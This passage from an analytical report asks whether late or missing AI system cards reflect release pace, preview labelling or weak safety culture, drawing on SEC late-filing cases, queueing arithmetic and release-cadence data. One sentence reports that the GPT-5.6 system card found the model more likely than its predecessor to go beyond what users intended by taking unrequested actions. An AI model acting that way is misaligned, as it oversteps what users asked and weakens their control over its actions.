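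Some of the harmless reasons companies gave for filing late were misleading. In 2021 the SEC charged eight companies that had announced restatements 4 to 14 days after filing late-filing notices that didn't mention them, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Eight Companies and Signals Need for Better Disclosures About Delayed Filings*. The SEC used data analytics to find notices that were soon followed by a restatement (Cooley PubCo, 2021). More cases came in 2023. Mondaq's *SEC pursues violations of Rule 12b-25* gives the example of ReShape Lifesciences, whose notice used the stock phrase that it could not file "without unreasonable effort or expense". The SEC alleged that the companies in these cases already knew a correction was coming. They settled for $35,000 or $60,000 each, without admitting or denying the allegation.

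Google's explanation for the late Gemini 2.5 Pro card, that the model was experimental, resembles the innocuous ones in these notices. Experience in finance is a reason to check such an explanation against later events, but not to assume it is false.

### What made lateness informative

Lateness is useful evidence about company accounts because four conditions are all met. Clinical trials meet three of them, and system cards so far partly meet one.

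| Condition | Annual reports | Clinical trials | System cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | 60 to 90 days after year-end | One year after primary completion | Day of deployment under SB 53, for models it covers |
| Many filers | Thousands of companies | Thousands of trials | A handful of companies |
| Uniform document | Prescribed contents, audited accounts | Standard results tables | From six pages to more than 300 |
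| Outcome to check against | Restatements, delistings, control weaknesses | None in these audits | None agreed |

An AI developer also has more control over its deadline than a company filing an annual report. A company can't normally postpone the end of its financial year, so it may file late because the work took too long. A developer can always publish its system card on time by launching later. Lack of staff is therefore a weaker excuse for a late card, and a late card may be better evidence of priorities than a late annual report. But an on-time card is weaker evidence than an on-time annual report, because a card with little detail can meet the deadline, whereas a proper annual report needs audited accounts.

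Even in finance, general conditions affect how often reports are late. CFO Brew's *Late 10-K filings increased last year* (2024) quotes one explanation for the increase, a combination of pressure from regulators and a shortage of accountants. Comparing organisations in the same year is therefore safer than treating a year with more late reports as evidence that any one of them has declined.

The number of releases needed to test system cards depends on how strongly lateness predicts the outcome. Suppose a researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 0.05 level. If the bad outcome follows a share p₁ of late cards and p₂ of punctual ones, and p̄ is the average of the two, each group needs about this many releases:

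n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a link as strong as the one between late annual reports and weak controls (63 and 7 per cent) requires an n of only 11, while detecting one as weak as Gillette and colleagues' first result (7.3 and 5.7 per cent) requires about 3,700. This report lists only eight late or missing cards, so a very strong link might be detectable within a few years, but a weak one probably never will be.

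Testing whether late system cards predict safety problems would require an outcome to count. Corrections to safety results are the closest equivalent to financial restatements, but developers mostly decide whether to make them, whereas an auditor or the SEC can also prompt a restatement. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could provide something closer to financial reports on internal controls, if the published versions state plainly which rules a developer broke.

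Developers could adopt the late-filing notice much sooner. A developer that releases a model without a system card would publish a short statement the same day, giving the reason and the date it expects to publish the card. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI gave their reasons only when journalists asked, or not at all. A notice would let anyone check the reason and the date against what the company later did, as the SEC did with its eight companies.

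## Release pace and product decisions as explanations

In 2025, Google defended a missing system card by saying the model was experimental, and OpenAI defended one by saying the model was not at the frontier. A company could also say that it releases models faster than its staff can document them, or that it writes one full report for a whole family of models. If these ordinary business practices account for most late cards, lateness is poor evidence of safety culture.

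### What each explanation predicts

If system cards are late because staff can't keep up with releases, the delays should grow when releases come closer together and shrink when the company hires more people or slows its releases. Every model should still get a card eventually, because a backlog would only delay it.

If labels and definitions are the cause of late and missing cards, release pace shouldn't matter. We would expect late or missing cards for previews and minor variants, and launch-day cards for flagship models released without a preview label.

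If weak safety culture is the cause, a company's system cards should be late across its products, including flagships, even in months with few releases and for models not labeled as previews.

| Situation | Too many releases | Labels and definitions | Weak safety culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases come closer together | Lag grows | No change | Lag may grow, and the company adds no staff |
| Flagship with no preview label | Late only in busy periods | On time | Sometimes late |
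| Preview or minor variant | Late only in busy periods | Late or undocumented | Sometimes late |
| Company plans no card | Not explained | Expected for minor models | Possible |

The culture explanation, in the last column, makes the vaguest prediction. "Sometimes late" fits almost any record, so the explanation is hard to refute, and a late card is only weak evidence for it. The other two explanations make more specific predictions, which are more useful to test.

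### How much faster releases have become

Several counts of AI releases circulated in 2026. OpenAI's interval between releases ranged from six days to more than ten weeks, depending on what each count included.

The most useful source on release pace is *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), which lists 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven companies, counts same-day launches once, and checks the dates against the companies' announcements. The average gap between releases across the industry fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026. Segreto points out that much of that fall came from new companies starting to release models. A rival's launch does not add to the work of a company's own documentation staff, so the figures for single companies are the relevant ones. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from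 103 to 52 to 35.

The list has at least one gap. Segreto writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and ranks models, included Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in its index that same July.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) leaves out point releases, so it shows a slower pace. Two other charts use data collected by others. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which software generated at a user's request, takes its annual totals from a public list, the Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, by the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), draws on Artificial Analysis's catalogue. LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker* includes variants and has no clear author, so its figures are only a rough guide.

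| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Segreto | Flagships, seven companies | 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025, 23 by mid-July 2026 |
| SwiftAlerts | Major versions, five companies | In the year to mid-2026, Anthropic 6, OpenAI 5, Google 4 |
| Keenable | Language models, ten companies | 21 in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025, 55 by the end of July 2026 |
| Tunguz | Models from major companies | About 20 a month since November 2025, with no upward trend |
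| LMMarketCap | All models, including variants | In 180 days of late 2026, OpenAI 32, Google 18, Anthropic 16 |

The overall release rate has nearly levelled off. The tracker lists 55 releases in the first seven months of 2026, a rate of about 94 a year and only 12 per cent higher than in 2025, and Tunguz finds no increase. But OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing flagship models more and more often. If faster releases delay system cards, those two companies should have had growing trouble with their cards in 2026.

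GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* probably has a better dataset for testing this. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, collected the data to find out how often Europeans got models late. If the date of each model's first system card were added, researchers could compare the lag between release and system card with release pace at all four companies.

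### A queue for system cards

Suppose one team writes all of a company's system cards, one at a time, and takes 14 days on each. The company releases a model every 11 days, which is about Anthropic's rate if every variant counts.

The team starts the first card on release day and publishes it 14 days later. The second model comes out on day 11, but the team is busy until day 14 and finishes the second card on day 28, 17 days after that model's release. The third card takes 20 days. If s is the number of days a card takes and r the number of days between releases, then:

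lag of the nth card = s + (n − 1)(s − r)

The backlog grows by s − r, or 3 days, with each release. The tenth card is 41 days late, about as late as Grok 4's.

An earlier start helps, but only for a time. If the team begins work 14 days before the first release, the first card is on time, the second is 3 days late and the tenth is 27 days late. To publish all ten on time, it would have to start 41 days before the first release. A second team stops the delays from growing, because each team then gets a new model every 22 days. If work on each card starts 14 days before the model's release, two teams can publish every card on time.

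An easier remedy would be to release a model every 14 days instead of every 11, or to write short addenda for minor variants. If every second release needs only a four-day addendum, the average work per release falls to nine days and the backlog stops growing.

Irregular releases make a queue worse. Suppose releases are 20 days apart on average but come at random. The team is then busy for a share ρ = 14/20, or 70 per cent, of its time. For a queue of this kind, the average wait before work on a card can start is:

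wait = ρs / 2(1 − ρ)

That gives about 16 days, even though the team has spare time overall. But a company sets its own launch dates, so it can usually predict a crowded month and has less excuse than a hospital or a call centre for being unprepared.

The first late card might surprise managers. By the fifth, which is 26 days late in the example with one team, they must know what is happening and roughly what fixing it would take. If they still add no staff and keep the launch schedule, the queue results from their priorities.

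The cost of fixing it is hard to judge from outside, since companies don't publish the size of these teams. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, collected 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Writing one that long in 14 days would mean about 2,200 words a day, on top of running the tests. Specialists who can interpret a virology experiment are scarce, and more money wouldn't quickly increase their number. Even so, a second documentation team would cost a tiny fraction of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, which was nearly $10 billion according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

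### Does lag follow pace?

The Grok releases are the only series with enough dates to compare lag with pace.

| Model | Days since previous Grok release | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 22 | 0 or less |
| Grok 4.6 | 35 | 0 to 5 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 50 | −2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 59 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 69 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92 | 49 |

If the Grok 4.6 card was on time, the two late cards came after the two longest gaps between releases, when staff had had the most time to catch up. A backlog would produce the opposite pattern. With six releases, chance would produce this arrangement one time in 15, so it's suggestive at best. Long gaps probably come before bigger changes to the model, in which case the cards were late because each took more work, not because there were too many to write.

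xAI also released models less often than its rivals. Its nine Grok models from July 2025 to September 2026 were 55 days apart on average, and some of them were minor. OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing flagships alone every 29 to 35 days in 2026.

OpenAI's history doesn't fit the pace explanation either. Its longest lag, 87 days for GPT-4o, dates from 2024, when its flagships were 103 days apart. By 2026 it was releasing flagships about three times as often and documenting more of its small releases. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site lists an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, another for an October update to GPT-6 Luna, and even a card for an image classifier. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had planned no card for GPT-4.1. California's deadline may explain much of the change, and the lag of most of these addenda is unconfirmed. But if OpenAI had simply been overwhelmed, it would have documented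 fewer small releases as it sped up.

A backlog doesn't explain GPT-4.1's missing system card well. OpenAI published the card for o3 and o4-mini the same week it released GPT-4.1, so that work could have delayed GPT-4.1's card, but a delayed card would have appeared eventually.

Anthropic is the best example of a company that sped up without any known late card, though the lag between release and card is confirmed for only one of its releases. The average gap between its releases fell by three-quarters in two years, and Campsie and colleagues found that its cards were the longest on average. The faster pace may have affected other safety work, such as outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6.

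Release pace does seem to affect the quality of documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* reports that documentation "often does not evolve as models evolve", and that developers' version records are patchy or absent. Four companies released models in the first days of September 2026. One was OpenAI, whose card for GPT-6 Astra appeared promptly but needed important clarifications six days later. When many companies are releasing models and a legal deadline applies, haste may be more likely to lead to mistakes in cards than to delays.

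### What a preview label means

Google explained the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro card by calling the model experimental, a term it once defined on its *Experimental models* page. Experimental models were available to all users but not meant for production use. Google might replace one without notice, and it didn't guarantee that any of them would become a stable model. It said it released them partly to collect feedback and to "highlight the pace of innovation" at the company.

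Because an experimental model might never become stable, a card that Google promised for the stable version might never come due.

Google's release log makes its 2025 explanation look even weaker. On 4 April, the day after Doshi described Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental release, Google launched a public preview of the same March model "with billing enabled". It was charging developers for the model 12 days before it published the first card.

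The log also contains a good test of the label explanation. Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview in November 2025 and shut it down 111 days later without making it generally available. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed as a preview in February 2026, and the log lists no general release for it either. After Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next top model to reach general availability was Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, nearly 16 months later. If Google had kept to the practice Doshi described, it could have gone all that time without publishing a card for its best model.

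Google later published model cards promptly for releases it still labelled as previews. The Gemini 3 Pro card was ready before the launch, since Goldman (2025) reported that Google put it online and withdrew it some hours early, and that developers passed copies around. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is dated February, so it came at most nine days after the release. Google had stopped using the preview label as a reason to wait, so the label can't have made a prompt card impossible in March 2025.

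### Variants, families and the frontier

Developers can document minor variants too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) covers a small, cheap model that was released as a preview, so Google had two possible excuses for not writing a card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash cover models released 23 days apart. Google evidently still produced all three cards, each dated to the month of its model's release. The dates don't include the day, so the cards could have lagged the releases by up to 28, 10 and 18 days respectively.

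Writing one report per family is easier to justify, because related models share training data and many test results. But the opening note of the Gemini 3 Pro card no longer includes Google's 2025 promise of one technical report per family.

A single report on a model family can also hide differences between the models. Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate versions of the training data summaries that EU law requires for models in the same family. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found that these often had important technical and legal differences, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. A shared document can avoid hiding such differences by giving separate results for each model. OpenAI's card for the three GPT-5.6 models mostly does this, but one test, which simulates how often the model would give harmful answers in real use, covers only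 the largest.

The frontier label is the loosest of the three. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that countries disagree over definitions and scope, and so do American states. A company that decides for itself which models are at the frontier can therefore defend almost any choice.

Even read generously, none of these labels excuses the late or missing system cards for the flagship models GPT-4o, Grok 4 and Grok 4.5. OpenAI could say that GPT-4o's voice mode, which takes up much of the model's card, was released later than the rest of the model, but xAI has no comparable defence for either Grok model.

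The variation within each company weakens the culture explanation, since a fixed trait would show up across a company's models. OpenAI published a system card for o3 on the day of release but planned none for GPT-4.1, and xAI was apparently early with Grok Code Fast 1 soon after being late with Grok 4. These differences are at least as striking as those between the companies. A careless company needn't be late every time, but so uneven a record suggests that the companies were deciding product by product.

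### Staged access and GPT-5.6

Sometimes a government influences who gets a model first. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 to around 20 companies whose participation the US government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied with the government's request but wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

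OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out the same day the first customers got access to the model. Anyone waiting for the wide release, which Axios expected on 9 July, could read it 13 days in advance. According to the card, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, though it rarely did so.

If OpenAI had waited for the wide release to publish the card, it would have been 13 days late by the usual measure. The company could have blamed the government with some justification, because OpenAI hadn't chosen the schedule. But the schedule wouldn't have fully explained the delay, since a developer can publish a system card during a limited release.

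Hundreds of millions of people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had a system card, while OpenAI supplied its model to about 20 companies with a detailed card. Release labels don't easily explain the difference, because both models were previews or something close to it. The law had changed between the two releases, and OpenAI may have judged that supplying 20 companies counted as deployment under SB 53.

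A system card published for a preview can't be final. OpenAI was still testing GPT-5.6 during the preview and planned an updated card for general availability. It also updated the GPT-5.5 card, dated 23 April 2026, a day later to add the safeguards for API access, according to an OpenAI note recorded by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' web pages. Publishing a card on the first day and updating it each time access widens seems the best way to handle staged releases.

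More limited releases are likely. GovAI counted several releases to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026, and in July Google limited its security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners. Anyone measuring lag should record whether the company or a regulator set the schedule. Otherwise they will confuse delays caused by regulators with delays chosen by companies.

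### A label is also a decision

The two explanations overlap because the company chooses the label. A company that calls a model a preview when anyone can use it, and then holds back the system card for that reason, is deciding what the public learns and when.

Controlling for whether a release is labelled a preview can hide a difference between companies. Suppose companies A and B each make ten releases, and A calls two of them previews while B calls eight of them previews. Both publish system cards late for half of their previews and on time for everything else, so A has one late card and B has four. A researcher who controls for the label will find that 50 per cent of previews had late cards at both companies and conclude that they behave alike. But B's customers went without a card four times as often, because B used the label four times as often.

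The label is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect, so controlling for it removes part of the effect that the researcher wanted to measure. But if B releases more previews because it makes more research tools, the raw comparison is unfair to B. The safest course is to publish both the raw and the adjusted comparisons, along with how many people could use each preview.

Companies also choose their launch dates, and can hold back a flagship when they think it isn't good enough. In July 2026, Google released three Flash models while partners were still testing its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro. According to The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models*, the flagship was months behind schedule because Google wanted to improve the model's coding. Google's release log lists no public release of Gemini 3.5 Pro, and goes from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon.

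Waiting for its first card would have delayed the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 22 days. There is more commercial reason to delay a flagship that codes badly than one without a card, since bad coding loses customers and a late card loses hardly any. That is also a fair description of the company's priorities at the time.

Calling a release a "preview" is a more convincing excuse for a missing system card if the company published its rule for previews beforehand. For example, a company could publish a rule that previews with fewer than 1,000 users get a card only at general release. People might criticize that rule, but outsiders could check whether the company followed it. A rule deserves much less trust if a spokesperson first mentions it when a journalist asks about a missing card.

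### Records that would tell the explanations apart

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about what happened inside the companies. Knowing, for each release, when the company finished its tests for severe risks, finished the system card, and launched the model would resolve much of it.

If the tests and the late card were both finished before launch, the company held the card back for product or publicity reasons. If the tests were finished but the card was waiting behind others, the delay came from a backlog. If the tests were unfinished, the company launched the model without knowing the results, which points to weak safety culture.

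Outsiders can sometimes estimate the second date because PDF files usually record their creation date, though exporting a file again resets it. The early copy of the Gemini 3 Pro card accidentally gave outsiders another way to estimate the second date.

Google's internal launch checklist would be more revealing. According to the Gemini 3 Pro card, the model met "required launch thresholds" for child safety, so Google has at least some fixed conditions for a launch. It is not publicly known whether a finished card was also a condition or could be completed afterwards. If it was a condition and a manager waived it to keep a launch date, the manager put the schedule ahead of safety disclosure. If the checklist had never required a card for previews, staff were following a product rule, and the criticism belongs with whoever wrote that rule.

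Staffing records would show whether a company responded to a backlog. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI, so a researcher could check whether either company sought more people to test and document models as releases sped up. This would be only a rough check, because not every advertisement leads to a hire and the people who write system cards may have job titles that don't mention that work.

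Finally, someone approved each release that went out without a card. According to Google, its Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions for Gemini 2.5 Pro and reviewed results from the company's assurance tests. The council's minutes would show whether it knew that the public had no card and whether anyone objected. If the council knew and still approved the launch, the people responsible for safety chose to delay the card. If nobody had told them, Google had a problem with its launch process that a checklist could fix.
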